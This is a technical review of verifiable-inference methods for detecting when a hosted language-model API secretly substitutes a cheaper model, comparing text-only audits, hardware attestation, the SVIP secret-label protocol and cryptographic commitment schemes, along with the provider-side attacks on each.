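# Verifying which language model answered: secret-based and cryptographic schemes compared on resistance to model substitution

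## What a hosted model's user cannot see, and what there is to verify

Larger language models need more memory and computing power than most of their users own. Companies therefore run the models on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network. The user names a model, sends a prompt and pays by the amount of text. The provider returns a reply, but nothing in it shows which model wrote it. Researchers in *verifiable inference* (inference means running a trained model) look for evidence that the provider could send with the reply so that somebody can check which model wrote it.

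The verifier may be the user, an outside auditor or a marketplace. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a marketplace, where a platform connects users with small firms and individuals who rent out spare computing power. The platform prepares the check once for everybody. In other settings, the seller is a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to somebody else's model and may forward them to the wrong one.

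A provider could advertise and charge for a model M with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) but serve a model M′ with 7 billion. Sun and colleagues use nearly this case, with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as M and its Llama-2-7B as M′. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token reply therefore requires about 140 trillion operations on M and 14 trillion on M′. At 16 bits per parameter, M needs 140 GB of memory, more than a single 80 GB graphics card holds, while M′ needs 14 GB.

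Providers do seem to act on this incentive. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found that 187 research papers had used 17 "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which an API offers a given model) from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's replies with those of known models. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, as Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) recount in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they do not extend the result to the 14 services they did not test.

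### What a provider can swap

Substitution comes in several grades. From coarse to fine:

- **Another model.** The provider runs M′ for M on every request. M′ may be a smaller sibling, an older release or a model from a different family.
- **A quantized copy.** The provider rounds M's weights to fewer bits. At 8 bits the 70B model shrinks from 140 GB to 70 GB, at 4 bits to 35 GB. The network is the same, and its behaviour changes only slightly.
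- **Skipped layers.** The provider runs, say, 60 of M's 80 layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, it can use fewer of them.
- **Partial substitution.** M′ answers a fraction of the requests, or writes a fraction of the tokens. If M′ takes one request in ten, the provider saves about 9% of its computation in the 70B/7B case, and nine replies in ten are genuine.
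- **A cached reply.** The provider returns a stored answer to an earlier, similar request. M may well have written it, for somebody else's prompt.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds that a provider can save money while still running the named model by dropping the early part of a long conversation, changing a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) or cutting the reasoning that the model does before it answers. Some substitutions have no dishonest purpose, though the user still gets something other than what the invoice lists. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions providers that reroute requests when the servers for M are busy.

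### One request from the inside

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for the token, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. The model uses the final layer's hidden state for the last token in the text to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The provider's software draws one token according to these probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is.

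The model works in two phases. During *prefill* it processes all 500 prompt tokens in one parallel pass, because they are all known in advance, and produces the first token of the reply. During *decoding* it produces the remaining 499 tokens in 499 further passes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Graphics cards handle the parallel pass efficiently but spend much of the sequential passes fetching weights from memory. Once the reply exists, anyone who has M can run the prompt and reply through it together, 1,000 tokens in one prefill pass, and obtain the hidden states that M assigns to the reply, even if M did not write it.

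A run's *trace* is the record of its intermediate values. For this request, even a trace with only one hidden state per token per layer contains 80,000 vectors, or about 1.3 GB at 16 bits per number. No provider will send that with a 500-token answer. With cryptography, a provider can commit to a particular trace without sending it.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A provider can therefore use a hash as a simple *commitment*, which lets it prove later that it did not change its choice. Suppose it picks a digit from 0 to 9. It hashes the digit together with a long random string and publishes the result. Later it reveals the digit and the string, and the user recomputes the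 hash to check that it matches the published one. Without the random string, the user could hash all ten digits and find the match before the provider revealed it.

A *Merkle tree* extends this to many items. The provider hashes each item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight items, the provider can open the third by sending it with three neighbouring hashes; the user combines them and compares the result with the root. For the 80,000 hidden states above, opening one takes 17 hashes (544 bytes) plus the hidden state itself. The other 79,999 remain undisclosed, and the provider can no longer alter any of them.

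A *nonce* is a random value used only once. If the user sends a new one with each request and the evidence must incorporate it, the provider cannot replay a cached reply with evidence that was valid for an earlier request.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The provider used the advertised model" can mean at least three things:

1. M ran on this prompt.
2. M chose these tokens.
3. M is the model that the name promises.

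A provider can make the opening claim true and the next one false with only a prefill pass of M. It runs M over the 500 prompt tokens, keeps the hidden states as evidence, and generates the reply with M′. It can also run M over the finished reply, so that hidden states from M exist for all 1,000 tokens even though M′ generated the reply. To catch this, a verifier has to check whether M would have drawn those tokens under the agreed sampling rule. This is harder than checking whether M processed them, because sampling is random and many of the small model's choices are also plausible for the large one. If every token of a reply drafted by the small model satisfies M's sampling rule, Song counts the procedure as legitimate speculative sampling, an established technique in which a small model drafts and the large one checks.

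A commitment binds a provider to particular weights, but it cannot prove that those weights belong to the model the provider names. Suppose a provider commits to the weights of a 7B model and publishes the commitment under the name of its 70B model. Every later proof that the committed model wrote an answer will be correct, but the customer will be getting answers from the 7B model. Anyone can check for this when the named model's weights are public, by downloading them, computing the commitment and comparing. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that the provider used the same weights over time, and a trusted party with access would have to confirm that they belong to the named model.

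Song claims only that a proof shows the provider holds a trace that fits the committed configuration and produces the visible reply, up to public limits on how much of the trace may deviate. The proof does not establish which machine did the work, or when. Song argues that this is enough on economic grounds, because making such a trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest service.

### What the text gives away

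Any check can make two kinds of error. It can flag an honest provider (a *false alarm*) or accept a dishonest one (a *missed substitution*). Sun and colleagues use "false positive" for the missed substitution, while most other papers use it for the false alarm. Suppose a check makes each error on 5 replies in 100. One reply is then weak evidence, but Sun and colleagues calculate that 30 independent queries push both error rates below one in 100,000. The calculation assumes that a provider cheats always or never. If M′ answers one request in ten, the pass rate drops from 95% to 86%, and 30 queries cannot reliably distinguish the two rates.

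Error rates are much higher when text is the only evidence. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish Llama-2-13B's replies from those of six smaller models, then tested it on 10,000 more. It rejected 36.1% of the honest replies and accepted 58.9% of the substitutes, so it accepted honest replies five percentage points more often than substitutes.

Classifiers are probably more useful in general than that suggests. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. In their own experiments, which tested quantized copies, classifiers did no better than guessing. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.65% across eight quantized copies of four models and four kinds of classifier, where guessing gives 50%.

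A user can ask the model what it is, but the answer at best names the model family, so it can't distinguish a 7B model from its 70B sibling. Other models also identified themselves much less reliably when a system prompt told them they were LLaMA. Checking whether the outputs exactly match those of a known copy doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several commercial APIs and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attributed this to small numerical differences between graphics cards and serving software.

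### What the text-only audits of 2026 achieve

Recent audits send an endpoint a batch of requests and compare the replies as a group with what M would produce, instead of judging each reply separately. They detect outright replacement well.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses very simple questions, such as asking a model to pick a letter, a number or a colour, because models have stable preferences among such options. The auditor asks each of five questions 50 times, uses a chi-squared test to compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint, and combines the five results into one p-value. When each of 16 current models was substituted for each of the others, the test clearly separated honest service from full replacement. For the four advertised models with calculated costs, more than 99.5% of verdicts were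 correct, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It reports detecting all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms in 16 honest controls, and gives the cost of auditing even GPT-6 Astra as about $0.67.

Partial substitution is where these methods start to strain. Zhang, Zhang and Qin, who have endpoints generate random digits and strings, explain why with a short calculation. Let ε be the share of requests that M′ answers, and let q be the share of its replies that M would almost never produce. To see at least one such reply with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs

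$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\, q}$$

requests. With ε = 10%, q = 50% and δ = 5% that makes 60. But the formula works only if honest replies practically never look suspicious. For 60 requests and a 5% limit on false alarms, fewer than one honest reply in a thousand may do so. If the two models write alike, the auditor has to detect a slight shift in averages, and the cost grows with 1/ε²: half the substitution rate, four times the requests. In their trial with 17 commercial models, 80 requests exposed a 30% substitution with average probability 0.85, and honest endpoints set off the alarm 1.7% of the time. That average covers 218 of 272 pairs. The authors set the other 54 aside as too hard, many of them close relatives, which is the sort of pair a careful cheat would choose.

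The other difficulty is that honest providers choose temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and each choice changes the text. Miao and colleagues altered such settings while still serving the right model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the audits after minor changes, while GPT-6 Sol passed none after large ones, such as adding a persona to the system prompt. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, and they attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software.

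Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build the audit around this problem. They score each reply by how surprising it is to M itself:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability M gave it), $H_t$ is the surprise expected if M had drawn the token, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that surprise. An undocumented setting tends to shift all the scores in a batch together, so the auditor first adjusts a single temperature until the scores centre on zero. Replies from M′ remain as outliers. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with a threshold that covers 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table gives the probability of detecting substitutes for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with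 200 requests.

| Substitute | Replies | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | long | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | short | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

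A model from another family is detectable even at 5%. The previous release of the same model often isn't, and in the last row it goes almost entirely undetected, even with the requests doubled to 400. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed as honest on short replies. Audits also flagged one endpoint because of a system prompt it openly declared, 79% of the time with short replies and 99% with long ones. Mei and colleagues had classed that endpoint as a special case beforehand, but a user who relied on the verdict alone would have accused a provider that hid nothing. *AgentProv* (2026) raises the same concern about models that work as agents, and proposes comparing which software tools a model calls instead of what it writes.

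All these figures come from the designers of the respective tests, and nobody has yet replicated them. Even if the figures are accurate, the tests leave two gaps. First, a provider that recognises the audit can send those requests to M and everything else to M′, and it is not hard to recognise "pick a letter" when it is asked fifty times. Mei and colleagues use ordinary prompts instead, but they need M's weights to score the replies. Second, the result applies only to the endpoint during the audit, so a user cannot use it to verify which model produced a particular 500-token answer. The remaining approaches therefore rely on evidence from the provider about the computation itself.

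### Evidence from the chip

Hardware attestation is the main alternative to the secret-based and cryptographic schemes. Some processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, and the user checks the signature. If that software in turn checks the weights, the signature covers the model too. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the protection slowed Llama-3-8B on one H100 card only modestly, reducing throughput by 2.88% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.38% with one. The user has to trust the chip maker, which according to Song means trusting its root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). Song also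 points out that the method ties a provider to particular graphics cards and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Attestation also leaves open whether the weights are those of the named model, so the user needs a reliable list of weight hashes.

### Who has to hold the weights

The schemes that don't use trusted hardware differ most in who must have a copy of M. In some, the verifier recomputes part of the run and compares hidden states or tokens. To do this, the verifier needs the weights, the complete prompt including any hidden instructions, and often the random seed used for sampling. An auditor with a contract might have all of these, but a customer of a closed model never does.

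Other schemes rely on weights that anyone can download, so the user doesn't need to hold them. In SVIP, for example, the platform uses M to prepare a small checking program, and the user runs only that program. Song classifies SVIP among schemes whose verifier holds the weights, though that description fits the platform better than the user. SVIP works only for models with public weights.

In the remaining schemes, only the provider has M. The provider commits to the weights once, then proves statements about each run in *zero knowledge*, meaning that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. FlashProve and Song's design both aim to do this. Of the three arrangements, only this one suits a company selling a secret model to strangers, but it requires by far the most computation from the provider.

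## Secret labels on hidden states: the SVIP protocol

SVIP requires the provider to send a short list of numbers with each reply. The numbers are derived from the hidden states that M produces when it processes the prompt. M must process the prompt to answer anyway, so an honest provider needs almost no extra computation. A provider that runs only M′ should be unable to produce numbers that pass the user's check. The design dates from 2024, and Sun and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in November 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

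### A first version without the secret

Let x be the prompt and $h_M(x)$ the last-layer hidden states that M computes for it, one vector per token. For a 500-token prompt on the 70B model that comes to about 8 MB, too much to send with every answer. The platform therefore trains a small network g that compresses the hidden states into one vector z of 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB:

$$z = g(h_M(x))$$

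The provider runs g and returns z with the reply. The user feeds z into a second small network, f, which predicts a *label* y(x). The label is a property of the prompt that the user can compute without a language model. Sun and colleagues use the set of words that occur in the prompt. For example, if the vocabulary is only a, b, c and d, the prompt "abcc" has the label (1, 1, 1, 0). The user accepts the reply if f(z) equals y(x).

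The platform trains f and g together on hidden states from M only, minimising the error of the guess, and leaves M unchanged. Other language models presumably also encode which words a prompt contains, but they arrange this information differently, and g fits only M's arrangement. So the guess is usually wrong when the hidden states come from M′.

This version is easy to cheat. The user never sees hidden states, only z, and any z that makes f output the right label will pass. The provider has the prompt, so it can compute the label, and it can obtain f by signing up as a user. It then starts from 1,024 random numbers and adjusts them step by step until f gives the right answer:

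$$\tilde z^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \ell\big(f(\tilde z),\, y(x)\big)$$

Here ℓ measures the error. Sun and colleagues tried this against a check for Llama-2-13B whose label recorded which of the 100 most frequent tokens appeared in the prompt. After 100 steps, the forged vector gave exactly the right label for 99.90% of 10,000 prompts, and they ran no language model to produce it. A provider could also fine-tune M′ until its hidden states produce the label. Both attacks depend on knowing the label, so SVIP hides it.

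### Hiding the label

The platform draws a secret s of 48 random bits and gives it to the user but not to the provider. The label now depends on both the prompt and the secret. A labelling network takes a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning, which a small public model computes, combines it with s and outputs y(x, s), a list of 128 numbers. The platform trains this network to put the labels of one prompt under two different secrets as far apart as possible:

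$$\min\; -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y(x,s) - y(x,s') \rVert_2$$

With that objective alone, the network could give each secret one fixed label regardless of the prompt. A second loss term prevents this by keeping the distance between two prompts' labels close to the distance between the prompts' meanings.

An honest provider now has a problem too, since z must lead f to a label that depends on a secret the provider doesn't have. The platform solves this by sending the provider a disguised form of the secret. A further network t, which the platform keeps to itself, turns s into a vector t(s) of the same length as one of M's hidden states. The provider puts this vector in front of the prompt's hidden states, as if it belonged to one more token, and runs g on the whole:

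$$z = g\big(t(s) \oplus h_M(x)\big)$$

The sign ⊕ means joining end to end. The user computes f(z) and y(x, s) and accepts if the straight-line distance between them is small enough:

$$\lVert f(z) - y(x,s) \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

To set η, the platform measures this distance on honest runs and picks the value that 95% of them stay under. The design therefore accepts a false alarm rate of up to about 5%. Guessing the secret rarely works, because a wrong secret produces a label that misses by more than η in 99.47% of cases for Llama-2-13B and 99.87% for Llama-3.1-70B.

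The protocol depends on the platform, a third party that trains the networks, draws the secrets, sends s to one side and t(s) to the other, counts the queries made under each secret and decides when to replace it. If the platform leaks secrets to a provider, the provider can compute the labels and forge vectors as in the first version. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to remove the third party safely, and that the protocol lacks the strict guarantee of a cryptographic proof.

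SVIP's check is fast. On one Nvidia L40S graphics card, running g takes the provider less than 0.002 seconds per query, and the user's part takes less than 0.006 seconds. By comparison, zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system, needs 803 seconds to prove one Llama-2-13B run. The user's networks occupy 1.4 GB of memory, which an ordinary graphics card can hold.

### Accuracy

Sun and colleagues trained the check for five advertised models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from real chatbot conversations. The six substitutes ranged from GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Llama-2-7B. For each advertised model, they paired each of 10,000 prompts not used in training with 30 random secrets. They also tested the same networks, with the same η, on ToxicChat, which contains many abusive or manipulative requests, and web_questions, which contains short factual questions such as "who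 does joakim noah play for?". The table gives the false alarms, and the missed substitutions for whichever of the six substitutes passed most often.

| Advertised model | False alarms: chat | ToxicChat | web_questions | Missed: chat | ToxicChat | web_questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 4.41% | 3.40% | 6.80% | 2.44% | 5.12% | 3.27% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 3.47% | 15.35% | 5.72% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
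| OPT-30B | 3.42% | 2.56% | 6.37% | 0.83% | 0.18% | 0.24% |
| Falcon-40B | 3.02% | 10.30% | 15.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.13% | 9.24% | 13.18% | 2.07% | 6.47% | 4.25% |

On chat prompts, this check is far better than the text classifier from the same paper, but on unfamiliar prompts its false alarm rate rises to as much as 16%. Sun and colleagues call the increase slight, which understates it for Falcon-40B, where the rate is five times as high. Training on the kind of prompt the check will be used on seems to fix the problem. When they trained and tested it on mathematics problems or on programming tasks, false alarms stayed below 2.3% and missed substitutions at or below 1.4%.

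The low rates of missed substitution in the table show how SVIP handles a provider that makes no effort to imitate M. None of the substitutes has hidden states of the same length as any of the advertised models, so Sun and colleagues multiplied the substitutes' hidden states by a matrix of random numbers to make them fit. The simulated provider therefore scrambles its hidden states before sending them. For Llama-2-13B, the result was hardly different from sending pure noise. Random hidden states passed 1.97% of the time, and those of real substitute models passed between 1.75% and 2.44% of the time.

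Sun and colleagues also tested no substitute with more than 7 billion parameters and no quantized copy of M, so their results don't cover the closest substitutes. A quantized copy has hidden states of the right length, so it needs no random matrix, and their values differ only slightly from M's. Because the check is designed to tolerate some deviation, a good 8-bit copy would probably pass.

### When M′ answers only some of the requests

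Every reply under SVIP carries a vector, so the user can test ordinary traffic instead of sending special audit questions. This helps detect a provider that cheats only occasionally. The two error rates determine how many replies the user needs to test.

Take Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-2-7B as the substitute. An honest reply passes with probability $p_1$ = 96.87% and a substituted one with probability $p_0$ = 0.81%. If M′ answers a share ε of the requests, the overall pass rate is

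$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1 + \varepsilon\, p_0 = 0.9687 - 0.9606\,\varepsilon$$

At ε = 10% that makes 87.3%. To tell 87.3% from 96.9% with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, the user needs about

$$n = \left(1.645 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + \sqrt{p_\varepsilon(1-p_\varepsilon)}}{p_1 - p_\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

independent queries, which comes to 75. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives 80 queries, with an accusation if six or more fail. The other rows follow in the same way, with the provider's saving taken from the 70B/7B case.

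| Share answered by M′ | Pass rate | Queries needed | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72.9% | about 20 | 22.5% |
| 10% | 87.3% | about 75 | 9% |
| 5% | 92.1% | about 230 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 95.9% | about 4,100 | 0.9% |

Most of the queries needed to detect substitution are needed because honest replies sometimes fail the check. If they never did, a single failure would prove substitution, and the user would have a 95% chance of seeing one within 30 queries at 10% substitution, or within about 300 at 1%. Still, a regular customer sends 75 queries in an ordinary week, and a provider gains little by cheating so rarely that detection takes thousands of queries.

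If M′ produces 10% of the replies, a single reply that fails the check has about a 78% chance of having come from M′, and one that passes has less than a 0.1% chance.

These figures depend on the user knowing $p_1$. Sun and colleagues propose using expectation-maximisation to estimate $p_1$, $p_0$ and the share of substituted replies together from the sequence of passes and failures. This can't work as described, because one pass or failure per request reveals only the overall pass rate. A rate of 87% could come from either a provider that substitutes the model on a tenth of its requests or an honest provider with 13% false alarms. The platform has to measure $p_1$ beforehand, on the kind of prompts that the user sends.

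With Llama-3.1-70B, an honest provider passes 86.8% of the checks on web_questions, slightly less often than a provider that substitutes another model 10% of the time passes on chat prompts. A user who asked 80 short factual questions and applied the rule of six failures would accuse an honest provider about 96% of the time. If the platform first measures the pass rate for such questions, the rule becomes fair again, but detecting 10% substitution then takes about 220 queries.

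### Imitating the hidden states

A provider that wants to cheat properly would replace the random matrix with a trained one. In the *adapter attack*, it collects prompts together with the honest vectors that M produces for them under one secret. It then trains a small network a, the adapter, to convert the hidden states of M′ into a form that leads g to nearly the same vector:

$$\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\, g\big(t(s)\oplus h_M(x)\big) - g\big(t(s)\oplus a(h_{M'}(x))\big) \big\rVert_2$$

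Once the adapter works, the provider needs only M′ until the secret changes. Sun and colleagues repeated the attack under 30 secrets for each pair of models. For Llama-2-13B and OPT-30B, the forged vectors passed less than half the time when the attacker had at most 400 prompts. For Llama-3.1-70B, this held up to 600 or 800 prompts, depending on the size of the substitute. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend changing the secret every 400 to 600 queries.

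The standard of "less than half of the time" is strong enough against a provider that forges every vector. With a pass rate of 50%, eight queries are enough to expose it at the same 5% error rates. But if the provider serves M′ on one request in ten and forges the vector only on those requests, the overall pass rate is 92.2% instead of 87.3%, and the user needs about 240 queries instead of 75.

A bigger problem is that the limit counts only the queries that users send. The weights of M are public, and the provider has g and t(s) because it needs both to answer honestly. It can therefore privately compute honest vectors under the current secret for as many prompts as it likes. A thousand prompts of 48 tokens, the length used in the experiments, take about as much computation as 48 ordinary requests with 1,000 tokens each. If a secret lasts for 400 requests, that is a manageable amount of extra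 computation. The adapter may even remain useful after the secret changes, because M's hidden states do not depend on the secret, though Sun and colleagues tested each adapter only under the secret it was trained for. The most useful additional result would be how well an adapter performs when trained on tens of thousands of prompts.

A related problem is that the label doesn't depend on M. The user computes it from the prompt and the secret, while an honest provider uses M to arrive at it. A provider with M can run a few thousand prompts and apply f to the resulting vectors to get approximate labels under the current secret. It could then try to train a small network to predict labels directly from the text, or search for a secret that fits them. Neither attack has a published success rate, so SVIP's resistance to them is an open question. Its security depends on how hard the labels are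 to learn, and they may be easy to learn even if a 70B model is hard to imitate.

### Recovering the secret

The provider can also try to recover s from t(s). It signs up as a user to receive secrets, and it receives the matching t(s) as the provider. With enough pairs, it can train a network that maps t(s) back to s. It can then compute the labels of its real customers and forge vectors as in the version without a secret.

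Sun and colleagues measured how often such a network recovers a secret it has not seen before. Across the five models, it recovered none with up to 10,000 pairs, at most 2.7% with 50,000 and at most 6.4% with 100,000. The rate ranged from 12.4% for Falcon-40B to 40.1% for OPT-30B with 200,000 pairs, and from 59.9% to 92.3% with a million.

They again draw the line at 50% and so allow 200,000 secrets before the platform has to retrain the whole protocol. With 400 to 600 queries per secret, that produces their headline claim that SVIP can securely handle 80 to 120 million queries between retrainings. But for OPT-30B, an attacker with that many pairs knows two secrets in five. If the platform instead stops at the last point where the attack recovered nothing, the budget is

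$$10{,}000 \times 400 = 4{,}000{,}000$$

queries, a twentieth of the lower figure.

The attacker gets a pair only when the platform issues a secret to an account the attacker controls. If it controls one account in twenty, it has 10,000 pairs by the time the platform has issued 200,000 secrets, so the larger budget could be safe on a marketplace that keeps fake accounts rare. However, the experiment may understate the attack because it counted a success only if all 48 bits were right. If the network gets each bit right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it recovers the full secret in about 0.04% of cases, and a test with 1,000 secrets would most likely find no successes. Yet an attacker with 41 of the 48 bits correct has learned a lot and may be able to use that secret to produce a label close to the right one.

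Under the cautious limit, a marketplace with a million queries a day would have to retrain every four days. This is practical, since retraining takes 75 to 85 minutes on one graphics card. It is this quick because the platform runs M over its training prompts once and stores the hidden states.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that SVIP needs potentially expensive training for each model and that its security relies on actively refreshing the secrets. The measured retraining times make the first objection much weaker, at least for models up to 70B parameters. SVIP does depend on refreshing, and this is the more serious objection if a provider can generate its own training data between refreshes.

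### The vector covers the prompt only

SVIP computes z from the prompt's hidden states and does not use the reply. A passed check is therefore evidence that M processed the prompt, but the user has to assume that the model that produced the vector also wrote the reply. All the rates of missed substitution above depend on this assumption, because the simulated cheat always built its vector from the hidden states of M′. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the strongest attacker on SVIP is a provider that sends every checked query to M but uses M′ to write the replies.

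Because z does not depend on the reply, the temperature and the other sampling settings that cause false alarms in text-only audits do not affect it. An honest provider can therefore choose these settings freely.

The experiments covered even less than the full prompt. Sun and colleagues split each prompt into sentences and cut or padded every piece to 48 tokens. In a real conversation, the user's message follows a system prompt and earlier turns, which change the hidden states of everything after them. The platform would have to train the check on hidden states with such context. Otherwise, even an honest provider would have to run M a second time, on the bare text, to produce a vector that matches the training data, and that vector would not come from the run that writes the reply.

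## Serving one model while answering the check with another

Because SVIP's vector depends only on the prompt, a provider can send the verifier a vector from M and the user a reply from M′, which is a form of *parallel serving*. The vector is genuine, so a more accurate check would not expose the provider. The provider's savings depend on how often it has to run M, and on how many tokens.

### Recognising the check

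Parallel serving costs a provider least when it can tell a check from an ordinary request, as it can with some text-only audits. Sun and colleagues reject tests that use public benchmark questions partly for this reason.

In the 70B/7B example, a request takes 140 trillion operations on M and 14 trillion on M′. If a share c of all requests are checks and only these go to M, the provider spends on average

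$$140\,c + 14\,(1-c) = 14 + 126\,c$$

trillion operations per request. With one check in a hundred requests that makes about 15.3 trillion, 89% less than honest service. The cheat works because only the checks need evidence and because they look different from other requests. It fails if every reply must come with evidence, or if the checks resemble customers' requests so closely that the provider can't sort them.

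If the verifier asks for evidence only after the reply arrives, cheating is easier because the provider doesn't have to guess which prompts will be checked. It can answer everyone with M′, save the prompts, and run M only on the few the verifier later asks about.

### Does SVIP ask too late?

Ziyang Liu makes this objection to SVIP in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*. Liu describes SVIP's evidence as a hidden-state projection that the verifier requests after service. In Liu's comparison, an SVIP-style check accepted all 11 substitutes, four for Qwen3-1.7B and seven for Gemma-2-2B. Liu's protocol, in which the provider commits to its evidence before learning what the verifier will inspect, rejected all 11.

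The set-up of the comparison makes this result inevitable. In the SVIP test, the simulated provider sends every verification request to M. The check receives nothing that M′ computed, so it gives the same score whichever substitute wrote the replies, and the 11 misses are one attack counted 11 times. In the test of the new protocol, the provider commits to evidence from M′, which looks wrong. Liu does discuss a provider that serves M′ and commits to evidence from M. That provider passes, and Liu's only argument against it is that this costs nearly as much as being honest. So the experiment mostly compares a provider that runs M for the evidence with one that doesn't. It also didn't use SVIP's networks, secrets or labels, because Liu scored both sides with the new protocol's own measure.

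Liu's account of the timing doesn't match the published protocol either. Every reply includes its vector, so there is no later message for the provider to recognise. A provider that ran only M′ would have no valid vector to send.

Part of the objection still holds, though neither paper states it this way. Nothing connects the vector to the reply, so a provider can run M on the prompt and use M′ to write the reply, and the check passes as often as it does for an honest provider. Liu is therefore right that SVIP can accept any substitute, but wrong about why. The substitution takes more computation than Liu's description implies, because the provider has to run M on every prompt rather than only on the prompts that somebody checks.

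Sun and colleagues nearly concede the point. They call their design "prompt-side" and maintain that the prompt's hidden states give enough signal in their setting, but they suggest that evidence computed from the prompt and reply together, which they didn't test, might add security under some threat models. Their latest revision came two months before Liu's paper, so it doesn't address the objection.

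Liu lists a possible repair, also untested, in which the verifier sends a nonce after the reply, adding one more round trip. On its own, this would probably weaken the check, because a provider that had run only M′ could run M over the prompt once the nonce arrived. The repair would help only if the provider had already fixed its hidden states, for example with a commitment.

### Running M on the prompt only

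In the running example, M needs 70 trillion operations to process the 500-token prompt. M′ needs 14 trillion to process the same prompt and write the reply. The total of 84 trillion is 40% less than honest service. For a prompt of p tokens, a reply of r tokens, and models with N and n parameters, the provider saves the fraction

$$\frac{r}{p+r} - \frac{n}{N}$$

of the operations. With a 4,500-token document and a 500-token summary the saving is zero, because running M′ costs as much as it spares. With a 500-token question and 4,500 tokens of reasoning and answer, it is 80%. A prompt-only check is therefore a decent deterrent for work on long documents and a poor one for models that reason at length before they answer.

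This cheat works only if the evidence does not depend on the reply. If the provider must also supply hidden states for the reply's tokens, it has to run M over those tokens too.

### Running M over the finished reply

It can still do that after M′ has written them, in a single prefill pass over the prompt and reply. Song calls this "laundering". M processes all 1,000 tokens, which takes 140 trillion operations, the same as honest service. M′ adds 14 trillion, bringing the total to 154 trillion, 10% more than honest service.

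Laundering makes no sense when measured in operations, but it can save time. An operation takes less time during prefill than during decoding, when M has to fetch its weights again for every token. *PaSS* (Monea, Joulin and Grave, 2023) explains that a pass over several tokens often takes nearly the same time as a pass over one. In a laundered reply, M′ does all the token-by-token work with a tenth of the weights, and M needs only one pass.

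As a rough estimate, suppose the provider's graphics cards together read 14 TB per second from memory and perform 2,000 trillion operations per second, roughly what four Nvidia H100 cards might manage in practice. Reading M's 140 GB takes 10 milliseconds, so M needs about 5 seconds to write the 499 tokens one at a time. M′ needs half a second, and M's pass over the finished text takes another 0.07 seconds. Laundering therefore takes about 0.57 seconds, compared with 5.03 for honest service, even though it involves more arithmetic.

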